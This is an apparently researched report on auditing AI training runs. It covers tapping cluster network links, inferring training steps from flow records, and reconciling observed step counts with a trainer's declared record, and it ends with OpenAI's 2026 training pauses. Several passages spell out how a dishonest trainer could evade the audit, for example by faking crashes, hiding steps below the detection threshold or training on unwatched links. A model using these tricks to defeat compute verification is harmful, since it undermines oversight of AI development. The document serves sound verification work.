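Suppose the trainer moved the 512-GPU run to eight NVL72 racks, with 64 GPUs and two copies of the model in each. All the pipeline messages would then stay inside the racks, and the auditor could no longer use them to check the gradient count. The 20 gradient all-reduces per step would still cross between racks, because each group has members in all eight. With larger domains, even the all-reduces can stay inside. Cankaya says an entire frontier training run could take place inside one TPU pod without sending traffic past a tap on the links between pods, and expects a single NVL576 rack to be able to pre-train a model at the frontier of early 2026.

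Tapping these inner links is difficult. Baker and colleagues distinguish chip-level taps from server-level taps. A chip-level tap would have to sit on the connections between a GPU and its memory or between GPUs. These connections carry terabytes per second, NVLink (which links GPUs) is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory with the GPU, so the auditor would need modified versions of some of the most advanced hardware available.

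Server-level taps face less severe problems. The links carry around 100 GB per second, their specifications are more open, and the parts are easier to replace. But these taps miss more of the computation. Baker and colleagues think they might work better as a supplement to rerunning parts of the training than as a guarantee on their own.

Many of the inner links are copper, which is harder to tap than optical fibre. A splitter can divert some of the light from a fibre, but a copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on. Cankaya considers having the manufacturer modify the switch chip to copy some of its traffic, or having the auditor insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up the signal and retransmits it. Current retimers delay the signal by about 60 billionths of a second at each hop, and newer links would probably need slower ones. Both approaches require cooperation from a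 manufacturer and at least a year of preparation before production.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider having the GPU itself, running in a protected mode, fingerprint the traffic. NVIDIA's current version of that mode lacks the interface and the speed for this. Even if it had both, the auditor would have to trust NVIDIA.

### What taps would cost

Links to the outside world are the easiest to tap. For a run inside one data centre, they are also the least useful for counting steps, because the gradient exchanges never leave the building. A tap on these links records what goes in and out, such as commands, training data and finished weights.

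Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that hashes the content of everything that enters or leaves the cluster and sends the auditor only the hashes. The trainer keeps the data, and the auditor can later demand that the data behind a particular hash go to a secure facility for checking. The device also retransmits each packet with new timing and rewrites some header fields, so that the trainer cannot hide messages in either. It is meant to stop a trainer from getting the results of secret work out of the building, and it does not observe the work itself.

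When a training run spans several data centres, the sites have to exchange gradients over outside links, so those links become important for counting steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this case to later work, but they note that different organisations may control different parts of the route and that the auditor would have to combine records from sites whose clocks differ.

Cankaya estimates that the equipment for outside links would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. The estimate starts from a site with 200,000 GPUs that serves language models to users and sends roughly 600 gigabits per second outside the site. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts would cost about $885,000. Colossus 1, xAI's data centre of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

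Links inside the data centre carry far more traffic. Cankaya estimates that the links from a 256-GPU unit to other units have a capacity of about 205,000 gigabits per second. The proposal is to put a passive splitter on each of these links and have an optical switch connect them to a recorder one at a time, at random. Recording about 0.01% of the traffic would cost around $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price. Taps deeper in the network could raise the cost to 1.5% of that price. These figures cover only parts, not the physical security needed to stop anyone from bypassing the taps.

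Random sampling works well for checking content, because the trainer cannot predict which transfers the recorder will capture. It works poorly for counting steps, because a recorder that rotates among, say, 256 links watches each one only 0.4% of the time. If every link carried part of every gradient exchange, the auditor could join the records from successive links, but only by assuming that all the links belonged to the same run.

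Continuous flow records would need a receiver on every link. Cankaya's estimate for storage links works out to about $470 per receiver. At that price, 256 receivers would cost about $120,000, or 1% of the unit's price, excluding the chips that process the signals. Continuous recording therefore looks affordable for a large data centre, but this is a rough calculation from parts prices, and nobody has tested such a system.

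The splitters also weaken the signal. Cankaya expects a splitter that diverts 10% of the light to cause measurably more link failures across a large data centre. Some short links use multimode fibre, which, with standard cabling, has too little signal to spare for a splitter. Replacing the equipment at one level of an existing network would add about 1% to the data centre's cost, compared with 0.1% if the builder chose suitable parts from the start.

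For a worldwide agreement, Cankaya therefore proposes installing taps in phases, first on outside links, then on storage links within about a year, and on the links between GPUs over several years. The supply of optical switches is one bottleneck. At one switch per 256 GPUs, a world stock equivalent to 100 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs would need about 390,000 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

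### Missing links and missing clusters

A tap misses traffic that stays below its level of the network. Suppose the servers in each group of eight share a switch, and the auditor taps only the cables between groups. Eight servers hold 64 GPUs, enough for two copies of the 70-billion-weight model. The trainer could run extra steps within one group without sending any gradients past a tap.

One unwatched cable usually makes little difference to the count of a run on 64 servers, because every step sends gradients over many cables. The count falls short when a whole group of servers can communicate without passing a tap, or when the taps are offline. If the auditor recognises steps correctly, the observed count is then a lower bound:

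$$S_{\text{actual}} = S_{\text{observed}} + S_{\text{missed}} \geq S_{\text{observed}}$$

A lower bound can still expose a trainer who declares too few steps. If the trainer declared 100,000 steps and the auditor counts 120,000, watching more links could only widen the gap. But a count of 100,000 would not show that the trainer stopped there. And if the auditor counted only 80,000, the other 20,000 steps might have happened on unwatched links or not at all.

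The auditor has to account for every path between the servers to show that coverage is complete. Servers usually have storage and management connections besides the network for GPU traffic, and a trainer could send gradients over those at a lower speed. Cankaya notes that some data centres run several of these networks through shared switches, which makes the paths harder to separate. An inspector could compare the ports on each server with the list of taps and seal any unused ports.

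Baker and colleagues suggest cameras to detect tampering with the monitoring equipment. They also describe how nuclear inspectors check a facility's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms, a practice that could serve as a model for data centres. Neither measure would reveal a second cluster at a site the auditor doesn't know about.

### What flow records reveal about the trainer

Flow records contain no weights or training data, but they can reveal a lot about a model and how the trainer runs it. In the 512-GPU example, which GPUs send data to which shows the four pipeline stages and the 16 copies of the model. The 64 pipeline messages between neighbouring GPUs in each step show that there are 32 micro-batches.

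An auditor can also work out the model's size from the message sizes. If each GPU sends 8.2 GB of gradients per step and each gradient takes two bytes, the ring formula gives 2.19 billion weights per GPU. With 32 GPUs per copy, the model has 70 billion weights. The pipeline messages from one server add up to 67 MB per micro-batch, so an auditor who guesses that sequences are 4,096 tokens long can calculate that the hidden size is 8,192. The time between gradient exchanges shows how fast the cluster trains.

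Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the public information in their design reveals only the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model. An auditor who also had flow records could learn much more, even if the content were hashed. Cankaya's taps, for example, would log hashes along with packet headers and times, from which the flow records could be reconstructed.

A trainer could protect its layout better by letting only the result of the analysis leave the site. Baker and colleagues propose physical limits on the amount and content of the data that monitoring devices can send. They also describe isolated clusters for sensitive analysis, where the auditor secures the computers and the trainer controls what leaves the room. For step counting, the only output could be one number per day.

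The trainer would also want to check that nothing else gets out. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, an optical splitter on the line to the auditor gives the trainer a copy of every bit sent. The trainer can recompute the hashes from its own data but cannot alter the auditor's copy, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. A dishonest device could still hide information in the timing or order of its messages. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose sending the messages in their original order, in batches at fixed intervals.

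If a daily total differed from the declared record, the auditor could learn little about the cause from the total alone. The auditor and the trainer would therefore have to agree in advance on when the trainer must release the detailed flow records for a disputed day.

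## How is a step count recovered from traffic?

An auditor can recover a step count by counting gradient exchanges, since one happens at the end of each training step. The auditor first has to separate the training job's traffic from everything else on the network, and then identify each exchange and count it exactly once.

Suppose each step in the 512-GPU example takes five seconds, so 100,000 steps take just under six days. In each step, two neighbouring GPUs in a data-parallel ring exchange almost nothing for about 4.5 seconds, then exchange data for 20 gradient buckets in about half a second. The next step repeats the pattern with the same partners and the same amount of data.

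Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPulse*, use this regularity to find faulty network links. They note that the volume of each exchange is steadier than its speed, because some servers finish computing late and hold up the others. An auditor should therefore look for exchanges with the expected total volume rather than a particular peak speed. In their simulations of a network with 32 lower-level switches, comparing volumes from one step to the next revealed faults that affected as little as 1% of a link's traffic.

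FlowPulse gets the step boundaries from labels. A modified communication library writes the step number into the packets of one all-reduce per step, and the switches read it. These labels, like those Cankaya suggests, would come from the trainer's software, so an auditor who doubts the declared count has to infer the boundaries from the traffic itself.

### Separating the jobs on a shared cluster

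LLMPrism, by Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, already does most of this inference from flow records. A commercial training platform has used it since October 2024 to diagnose slow jobs. LLMPrism first works out which GPUs belong to the same job.

LLMPrism groups GPUs into jobs by which ones communicate with each other. Two GPUs belong to the same job if they exchange data or are connected by a chain of GPUs that do. In one test, LLMPrism found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs.

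In the 512-GPU example, an auditor using only this rule would count eight jobs instead of one. The first GPU in each server communicates over the network only with the first GPUs in other servers, the second only with other second GPUs, and so on. Only the tensor traffic inside the servers connects these eight sets of GPUs, and the auditor can't observe it. The auditor can still identify them as one job because they all use the same 64 servers.

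Joining sets by server works when each job takes whole servers. *GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a production cluster where a job that needs fewer than eight GPUs per server can share the server with other jobs. The auditor could then merge two jobs by mistake, and would need the operator's list of which job had which GPUs to tell them apart.

Timing can also show which GPUs train together. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system at Alibaba Cloud that looks for periodic bursts of traffic on network cards. It covers more than 40,000 connections between cards and customers' containers (isolated software environments), which belong to about 2,000 training jobs at a time. This approach could help an auditor who has only byte counters from the cards, since those counters do not record where the data went. But steps on that platform typically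 last about 30 seconds, so many of the 2,000 jobs must have similar rhythms. The system's published accuracy of over 98% concerns network failures, so it does not show how reliably the bursts separate one job from another.

Jobs on a shared cluster can also be very short. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the containers lasted less than an hour, which at 30 seconds per step is fewer than 120 steps. An auditor might have to decide which of thousands of such jobs were part of the declared run. Long and colleagues also report that traffic on shared clusters is less repetitive, so their simulator finds fewer patterns to reuse and gains less speed.

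Even on a cluster with only one trainer, the auditor should separate the jobs before counting. Otherwise the auditor could count a second training job's gradient exchanges toward the declared run's total without knowing that there were two models.

### Finding where one step ends

LLMPrism uses the gaps between one flow and the next to divide each pair's traffic into steps. It applies Bayesian change-point detection, a statistical method for finding when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. In the 512-GPU example, data-parallel neighbours start a new bucket about every 25 milliseconds during a gradient exchange, then pause for about 4.5 seconds.

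The method keeps track of how long the current pattern has probably lasted. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Falcon*, an earlier version of GREYHOUND, write this as a run length $r_t$, which grows by one with each measurement and returns to zero at a change:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the pattern changes at measurement } t\\ r_{t-1}+1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For each new gap, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the pattern has just changed. In a simplified form, with *h* as the chance of a change before the auditor sees the gap,

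$$P(\text{change}\mid \text{gap}) = \frac{h\,P(\text{gap}\mid\text{new pattern})}{h\,P(\text{gap}\mid\text{new pattern}) + (1-h)\,P(\text{gap}\mid\text{old pattern})}$$

About one gap in 20 separates two steps, so *h* is 0.05. Suppose a gap of 4.5 seconds has a probability of 5% under a new pattern and one in a million under the old one. The formula then gives a probability of more than 99.9% that the pattern has changed. If a slightly late bucket causes a gap of 60 milliseconds, which has a probability of 5% under a new pattern and 2% under the old one, the probability of a change is only 12%.

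The auditor has to choose the minimum probability for counting a point as a boundary. Falcon and GREYHOUND use 90%, but they apply the method to the lengths of whole steps to find slowdowns. The auditor also has to treat the long pause and the return to short gaps as a single boundary, or the step count will double.

The end of a step is harder to detect in traffic between pipeline neighbours. They exchange a message about every 70 milliseconds on average, and may pause for only about half a second during the gradient exchange. That pause is about seven times the usual gap, but a delay on a busy network could look similar. Once the auditor knows which pairs are data-parallel, it is therefore better to look for the end of a step in their traffic.

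### Telling gradient exchanges from pipeline messages

LLMPrism classifies the pairs by counting the distinct flow sizes in each step. This test was right for 96% of pairs on five jobs with known layouts.

LLMPrism still mistakes some data-parallel pairs for pipeline pairs, so it then checks whole groups of GPUs. If GPUs A and B hold the same weights, and B and C hold the same weights, then A and C must too. LLMPrism therefore joins the pairs it has already classed as data-parallel into groups, and if both GPUs of a supposed pipeline pair are in the same group, it reclassifies the pair as data-parallel.

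This brought the result on the five jobs to 100%, but the correction works only if enough of the first classifications are right. Suppose 16 GPUs communicate in a single ring. If LLMPrism misclassifies one pair, the other 15 links still connect all the GPUs, so the correction succeeds. A second misclassified pair splits the ring into two pieces, and nothing shows that they belong together.

If the buckets were equal in size, as in the 512-GPU example, every data-parallel pair would look like a pipeline pair, and the auditor would have no correct groups to build on. The auditor could then use the direction of messages as well as their size, because pipeline neighbours send data both ways for every micro-batch, whereas GPUs in a ring usually send their gradients only to the next GPU. A trainer who wanted to confuse the auditor could choose equal buckets, but would find it harder to disguise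 the direction and order of the messages.

### What the 0.3% error means

After classifying the pairs, LLMPrism marks the end of each step where the burst of data-parallel traffic ends. It places the pipeline messages between these marks to reconstruct each GPU's timeline. Jiang and colleagues compared the timeline with logs from a profiler, a tool inside the training software that records when each operation runs. The error was within 0.3% on one job with 1,024 GPUs.

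This is good evidence that flow records can show when steps begin and end, but it does not give an error rate for a step count over a whole run. An error of 0.3% in a five-second step is 15 milliseconds, which is too small to make an auditor miss the step. But a timeline could be accurate to the millisecond for every step it contains and still omit an hour of training because the recorder was off.

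The customers in these tests also had no reason to disguise their traffic. LLMPrism is meant to help an operator find out why a cooperative customer's job is slow, and an occasional missed step matters little for that. An auditor would need a test on a complete run with a known number of steps, preferably one where the trainer was trying to mislead the system.

### Looking for a repeating period

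Another approach is to look for the interval at which the whole sequence of communication repeats. Wu and colleagues do this with autocorrelation, which measures how closely a sequence resembles a shifted copy of itself. Give each type of communication call a number, and let $d_t$ be the difference between the *t*-th number in the sequence and the average. For a sequence of *L* calls, the autocorrelation at a shift of *k* calls is

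$$A_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{L-k}\,d_L}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_L^2}$$

Their program takes the first shift with a value of at least 0.95 as the period. The length of a step is the time between one call and the matching call one period later. The program requires no prior knowledge of the model or the training software.

Wu and colleagues tested the program on a model with 7 billion weights, using jobs with four or eight GPUs. Its estimates of the step time were within 1.2% on one server, 0.7% on two and 0.1% on four. The program intercepts calls to the communication library on each server, and these calls include the type of every collective. An auditor who has only network traffic would first have to reconstruct those calls.

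The threshold can also produce a false period. In the 512-GPU example, suppose the auditor records a 0 for each pipeline message sent by a GPU in a middle stage and a 1 for each gradient bucket. If we ignore the overlap between them, a step is 64 zeros followed by 20 ones. The correct period is 84, but nearly every entry matches the next, so a shift of one gives an autocorrelation of 0.93. With 55 buckets instead of 20, the same shift gives 0.97, and the program would stop there and report a period of one message.

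The auditor can avoid this error by ignoring the high values at very short shifts and looking for the first peak after the autocorrelation falls. That peak may still correspond to a micro-batch or a layer, so a period counts as a full step only if it includes a gradient exchange.

The formula also requires a fairly long stretch of traffic. Even for a perfectly repeating sequence, the autocorrelation at the correct period is 1 − *k*/*L*, because the shifted copy runs past the end of the data. To reach 0.95, the sequence must contain at least 20 steps, which take 100 seconds in the example and ten minutes on a platform with 30-second steps.

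### Turning the pattern into a count

Once auditors have identified the pattern, they can count the gradient exchanges one by one or estimate the count from the run's length or its total traffic. The example errors below assume a run of 100,000 steps.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Example of an error | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each gradient exchange | continuous flow records | one boundary missed per 1,000 steps | about 100 too few |
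| Divide the training time by the length of a step | start and end times, and the length of a step | step length estimated 0.3% too high | about 300 too few |
| Divide the total gradient traffic by the traffic per step | byte totals and the parallel layout | packet headers add 1% that the auditor did not allow for | about 1,000 too many |

Step lengths change during real runs, so dividing the time by the length of one step can give the wrong count. Wu and colleagues examined 27 jobs that each used 512 to 1,024 GPUs in July 2024. Sixteen had periods of slow training, which lasted 72 minutes on average. Network congestion was the sole cause in 13 of these jobs and a contributing cause in the other three.

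In one job with 1,024 GPUs, congestion cut the training speed by 85% for about two hours. If the 512-GPU example slowed down that much, a step would take 33 seconds instead of five. An auditor who still divided the time by five seconds would count 1,440 steps in those two hours, when the cluster had run only 216.

Counting each exchange avoids this problem because a slow step still ends with one gradient exchange. But the slowdown can make the boundaries between steps harder to recognise. Wu and colleagues measured delays on connections between servers with a standard deviation of 29% of the average, compared with 2% on NVLink inside a server. The traffic an auditor can observe therefore has less regular timing than traffic inside a server.

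Tests by Wu and colleagues also show how easily a change-point method can mistake ordinary variation for a real change. The method alone correctly determined whether there was a slowdown in 74 of 107 four-server jobs. They then added a check that dismissed a change if the average step time before and after it differed by less than 10%, which raised the number of correct results to 106. The one remaining error came from several successive slowdowns that were each below 10%.

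These figures concern slowdowns, so they don't give the error rate for step boundaries. But an auditor could use a similar check. If a supposed step contains only part of the usual gradient volume, the program has probably split one exchange in two. If it contains twice the usual volume, the program has probably missed a boundary.

This volume check should still work when the network has ordinary faults. Some networks spread the packets of each transfer evenly over all available paths. If there are 16 paths and the auditor taps one, the tap records about 0.51 GB of the 8.2 GB of gradients that a GPU sends per step. If one of the other paths fails, the tap records about 0.55 GB. That 7% increase is easy to distinguish from the doubling caused by a missed boundary.

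Training software can also change the pattern during a run. When GREYHOUND finds a slow GPU, it can move micro-batches from the copy of the model that uses that GPU to the other copies. A copy that went from 32 micro-batches to 24 would send 48 pipeline messages between neighbouring GPUs instead of 64, but it would still take part in one gradient exchange per step. GREYHOUND can also swap the roles of two servers to relieve a congested link, after a pause of about a minute. The GPUs then exchange data with different GPUs, so the auditor has to sort them into groups again.

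### How missed steps add up

Suppose a program misses one boundary in every 1,000 steps on average, and the misses are independent. Over 100,000 steps, it will miss about 100 and count about 99,900. The standard deviation is about 10, so most runs will have between 80 and 120 misses.

Programs can also count boundaries that don't exist. If *S* is the true number of steps, *p* the chance of missing a boundary and *q* the average number of false boundaries per step, the expected count and its approximate standard deviation are

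$$\text{expected count} = S(1-p+q), \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \sqrt{S(p+q)}$$

If the program also adds one false boundary per 1,000 steps, the two kinds of error cancel on average, and the expected count is 100,000 with a standard deviation of about 14. A correct total therefore does not show that the program identified each step correctly.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the total, but measuring those rates takes a lot of data. Suppose the auditor tests the program on 10,000 known steps and it misses ten. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.8 misses per 1,000, or 50 to 180 missing steps in a run of 100,000. This uncertainty is much larger than the random variation in the number of misses, which is about 20 steps either way.

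Real misses probably won't be independent either. Congestion lasts for minutes or hours, and a program that misses one boundary in that time is likely to miss more. If the same 100 misses came in ten bursts of ten, with the bursts occurring at random, the standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 32.

### Comparing data-parallel groups

The 512-GPU example has 32 data-parallel groups, and each one exchanges gradients in every step. The auditor can count the steps in each group separately and compare the counts. If one group shows no boundary where the other 31 do, the program has almost certainly missed one there.

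Comparing even three groups removes most independent errors. If each group has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing a given boundary, the chance that at least two of the three miss it is about three in a million. A majority vote would therefore miss an average of 0.3 steps in a run of 100,000.

The exchanges do not happen at exactly the same moment in every group. The last pipeline stage finishes its backward pass first, so its groups can start combining gradients while earlier stages are still computing. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for diagnosing slow training on clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, deals with such differences by comparing only GPUs with the same role. An auditor could likewise compare the eight data-parallel groups within each pipeline stage, then match the stages by allowing a short delay between them.

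Comparing groups cannot correct an error that affects them all, because their counts will still agree. If the system that collects the flow records fails for an hour, the counts for all 32 groups will miss the same 720 steps. If a network-wide pause interrupts a gradient exchange, the program may count it as two steps in every group.

A count based on pipeline messages can catch some of these shared errors. The auditor divides the number of messages between two neighbouring GPUs by 64, provided that the number of micro-batches has stayed the same. Splitting a gradient exchange in two would not add pipeline messages, so the two counts would disagree. Both counts would miss steps taken while the recorder was off, so the auditor also needs a log of the recorder's interruptions.

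## How is the observed count compared with the declared record?

Even a perfect count of training steps will usually be higher than the number an honest trainer declares. After a crash, the cluster repeats the steps since its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume training). Those steps appear twice in the network traffic but normally only once in the trainer's record.

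Suppose a trainer declares 100,000 steps on a cluster much larger than the 512-GPU one. Each step takes 40 seconds, so the run lasts almost two months. It is interrupted 400 times, and the cluster repeats 25 steps after each interruption, or 10,000 in total. An auditor who misses nothing therefore counts 110,000 steps. If the trainer's published chain lists each step once, an auditor using the direct comparison that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would wrongly accuse the trainer of hiding 10,000 steps.

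### Executed, retained and declared steps

Executed steps are all the weight updates the cluster carried out. Retained steps are those on the path from the initial weights to the final ones. Declared steps are those the trainer reports. In the example, the cluster executed 110,000 steps and retained 100,000, and the trainer declared 100,000. Traffic shows only the executed count, while an honest trainer usually declares the retained count.

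Deliberate restarts, as well as crashes, contribute to the difference. When a model stops improving, the trainer sometimes goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues with other settings, abandoning the steps already taken after that checkpoint. According to *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large training jobs start up, industrial developers return a model to a point where its error was still falling and then restart it several times for debugging. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, also lists changing the settings and reallocating processors among the reasons for interrupting a run.

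Trainers also run test and warm-up steps to check the hardware and software before a run or after a repair. (The same word describes the early part of a run when the optimizer makes small updates, but those are ordinary training steps and belong in the declared count.)

With *O* for the observed count and *D* for the declared one, the two should agree as follows:

$$O = D + R + B + T \pm e$$

*R* is the number of steps repeated after restarts, *B* the number on abandoned branches, *T* the number of test and warm-up steps, and *e* the counting error. In the example, *B*, *T* and *e* are zero, so 110,000 = 100,000 + 10,000.

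### Evidence for each term

The trainer supplies most of the numbers on the right-hand side, so the auditor needs something to check them against.

| Term | What the trainer should record | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Declared steps | a log with one entry per step, and the step number in the final checkpoint | the observed count |
| Repeated steps | the time of each crash, the last step completed and the checkpoint loaded | pauses in the traffic, and reads and writes on the storage network |
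| Abandoned branches | the checkpoint the trainer returned to, the reason and the discarded weights | the traffic before and after the return |
| Test and warm-up steps | a list of test jobs with their times and GPUs | short bursts of training traffic at those times |
| Counting error | nothing | tests on runs with a known number of steps, and a log of recorder failures |

Storage traffic can reveal checkpoints because saving one sends a lot of data at once. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of pre-training on 504 GPUs, used spikes in writes to the shared file system to find the last checkpoint in 23 runs that ended abnormally. It then measured the work lost in each run as the time from that checkpoint to the end of the run. An auditor with taps on the storage links could find checkpoints the same way, without relying on the trainer to report when it saved them. However, a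 spike doesn't prove that the cluster saved a checkpoint, because writing other large files could produce a similar one.

An auditor whose taps also fingerprint the data might be able to recognise repeated steps directly. According to *MoFa*, checkpoints store the optimizer state and random number generator seeds along with the weights. If training is also repeatable bit for bit, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require, a repeated step should send the same data as the original, so its fingerprints would appear twice. This method would not work for an abandoned branch, because the trainer changes the settings before continuing, and it could fail if replacement servers combine the gradients in a different order.

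### Matching the record segment by segment

A total of 10,000 repeated steps is hard to check, but a list of 400 dated restarts is much easier because its entries divide the run into segments and give the number of steps the auditor should find in each. The invented record below covers part of one day on a cluster that saves a checkpoint every 50 steps.

| Time | What the record says | Steps expected | Steps observed |
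|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:07 | steps 1–280, then a crash | 280 | 280 |
| 03:17–07:17 | restart from step 250, steps 251–610, then a crash | 360 | 360 |
| 07:17–09:00 | repairs, no training | 0 | 120 |
| 09:00–12:47 | restart from step 600, steps 601–940, then a stop by the operators | 340 | 339 |
| 13:00–17:27 | return to step 800 with new settings, steps 801–1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 1,200 steps retained | 1,380 | 1,499 |

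The auditor sees 299 more steps than the trainer retained. The two crashes explain 40 of them, and the return to step 800 explains another 140. The remaining 119 are the 120 unexplained steps during the repairs, minus one step that the auditor missed later. Perhaps the engineers tested the repaired servers and forgot to log it. The auditor can now ask about a particular 80 minutes of traffic, which the trainer should be able to explain from its job logs.

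How the remainder is spread over the segments also suggests a cause. One extra step per thousand in every segment probably comes from the counting program. If every segment's count is too high by the same factor, such as 1.25, the auditor has probably assumed the wrong number of gradient exchanges per step. Undeclared training would more likely appear as a block of regular steps during a period with no declared training, or as a segment that lasts longer than declared.

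A dishonest trainer could still make its record match the observed count. Suppose it stops after step 1,025, reports a crash, and claims to have returned to step 1,000, but actually continues from the weights it already has. The next 25 steps are new training, but the record lists them as repeats. After 400 fake crashes, the trainer has retained 110,000 steps and declared 100,000, and the traffic looks the same as in the honest example. At ten minutes each, the restarts would take about 67 hours of cluster time. The auditor would need to compare fingerprints of the supposedly repeated steps, or have some of them rerun from saved weights, to detect this.

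The trick doesn't help a trainer if the rule limits executed steps, because the auditor counts 110,000 executed steps whether the last 25 before each crash were lost or kept. A limit on executed steps is therefore easier to enforce, though it penalises trainers with unreliable hardware.

### How large an honest excess can be

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to Meta's figures cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training.

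That percentage gives a rough upper limit on the repeated steps. If a fraction *f* of the time was effective, and repeated steps do not count as effective, then

$$R \leq D\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

With *f* at 90% and 100,000 declared steps, the cluster could have repeated at most about 11,000 steps. The real number was probably well below that, because a crashed cluster also sits idle. If each of the 419 restarts had taken ten minutes, they would have used up 70 of the roughly 130 lost hours, leaving 60 hours, enough for about 5,000 repeated steps. The 10,000 in the example is therefore near the top of the plausible range for a run like Meta's.

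*The Ghost in the Datacenter* also cites a better result from ByteDance's ByteRobust system, which achieved 97% effective time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The same formula gives at most about 3,100 repeated steps per 100,000. But ByteRobust detects some faults only when the model's error or the size of its gradient jumps to several times its usual value. By then the fault may already have damaged the weights, so the trainer may have to go back further than the latest checkpoint.

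The loss per interruption varies too. In *From Detection to Recovery*, the 23 runs lost an average of 0.98 hours each, or about 22.6 hours in total. At five seconds per step, as in the 512-GPU example, the average loss would be about 700 repeated steps. Operators who stopped a run deliberately often did so just after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes, while some unexpected failures lost two to three hours. An auditor who allowed the average loss for every restart would therefore allow far too many repeated steps for a trainer with many planned stops.

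The number of interruptions is just as hard to predict. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, mentions a run with more than 105 restarts that never went longer than 2.8 days without one. It also mentions 127 training failures in 24 hours on a cluster of 64 discounted cloud machines, which the provider can take back at any time.

On the largest clusters, simple restarts could produce more repeated steps than retained ones. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes replacing failed machines without stopping the run, cites figures from a system called FT-HSDP for about 100,000 GPUs. Failures occur about every 18 minutes, a step takes about 20 seconds, and trainers commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps. The cluster therefore completes about 54 steps between failures, but needs 100 in a row to reach the next checkpoint. If failures strike at random, with an average of *M* steps between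 them and *K* steps between checkpoints, the expected number of executed steps for every *K* retained is

$$M\left(e^{K/M}-1\right)$$

With *M* = 54 and *K* = 100, this comes to about 290, so an honest trainer that retained 100,000 steps would have executed about 290,000. No operator would want to train this way, and the calculation ignores bursts of failures, which *PHOENIX* says can occur. With a recovery system that loses almost no work, the same hardware would execute almost no extra steps. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard allowance based on cluster size and has to rely on the run's dated restarts.

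### Setting a tolerance

After subtracting all the documented steps, the auditor still has a remainder *U*, which includes any counting error:

$$U = O - (D + R + B + T)$$

The auditor has to decide how large *U* must be to justify an accusation. A lower threshold catches more hidden steps but also produces more false alarms about honest trainers. The calculation below derives a threshold from the error rates in the earlier examples, but nobody has tested such a threshold in an audit.

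Suppose the auditor has corrected the count for the average number of missed steps, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 50 steps over a run of 100,000. That is roughly what results from combining bursts of missed steps with uncertainty about the miss rate. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations, or about 117 steps, gives a false alarm in 1% of honest runs. To be 95% sure of crossing that threshold, a dishonest trainer's excess has to be another 1.64 standard deviations higher. The smallest excess that the auditor can reliably detect is therefore

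$$(2.33 + 1.64) \times 50 \approx 200 \text{ steps}$$

or 0.2% of the run. Cutting false alarms to one honest run in a thousand raises this only to about 240 steps. An agency that audits many runs would probably accept that, since a false accusation could damage a trainer and make others less willing to cooperate.

These figures depend on complete restart entries. Without them, the auditor of a run like Meta's might have to allow for as many as 11,000 repeated steps. A trainer that repeated only 3,000 could then hide 8,000 other steps.

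The auditor can also set a tolerance for each segment. With 400 interruptions, the average segment has about 275 steps. If the counting program adds one false step per thousand at random, the chance of five or more false steps in one segment is about one in 100,000. Across all 401 segments, fewer than one honest run in 200 would have such a segment. The auditor could therefore investigate any segment with five or more unexplained steps. A trainer who hid two steps in each segment would escape this check, but the observed total would exceed the declared total by about 800 steps, four times the smallest excess the auditor can reliably detect.

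### Agreeing on the rules before the run

Small choices about what counts as a step can matter as much as the counting error. A crash may interrupt a gradient exchange, so the auditor sees part of a step that never changed the weights. If one crash in ten does this, 400 crashes produce 40 partial steps. The auditor and trainer should agree beforehand on whether to count them.

They also need to settle which jobs count as tests and how far back a restart can go. If the trainer commits to a checkpoint every 50 steps, an ordinary crash can explain at most 50 repeated steps, and a longer repeat needs its own entry. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already include the checkpoint interval among the details a trainer should commit to, although they want it for rerunning steps.

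If the parties don't agree on these rules until after the count is known, a trainer that sees 10,000 unexplained steps can describe them as tests, or add 25 steps to the reported loss from each of 400 crashes. An auditor who has already seen the result can likewise set the threshold just below or just above it.

Each day, the trainer could publish a hash of its restart entries and the auditor could publish a hash of the observed count before either reveals its figures. Neither could then adjust its numbers to fit the other's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count a late or missing answer to their sampling checks as a failure. Restart entries could follow the same principle, so that one filed after the deadline could not be used to explain any steps.

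### A claimed pause as a count of zero

A trainer that says it has paused training is declaring zero steps for the period of the pause. This is easier to check than a normal run in one respect, because there are no restarts or abandoned branches to subtract, but it is hard to establish what the declared zero covers.

OpenAI announced two pauses in 2026. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, but that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Earlier that month, OpenAI had paused only the internal activities with its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.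 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the company was pausing some work but not stopping.

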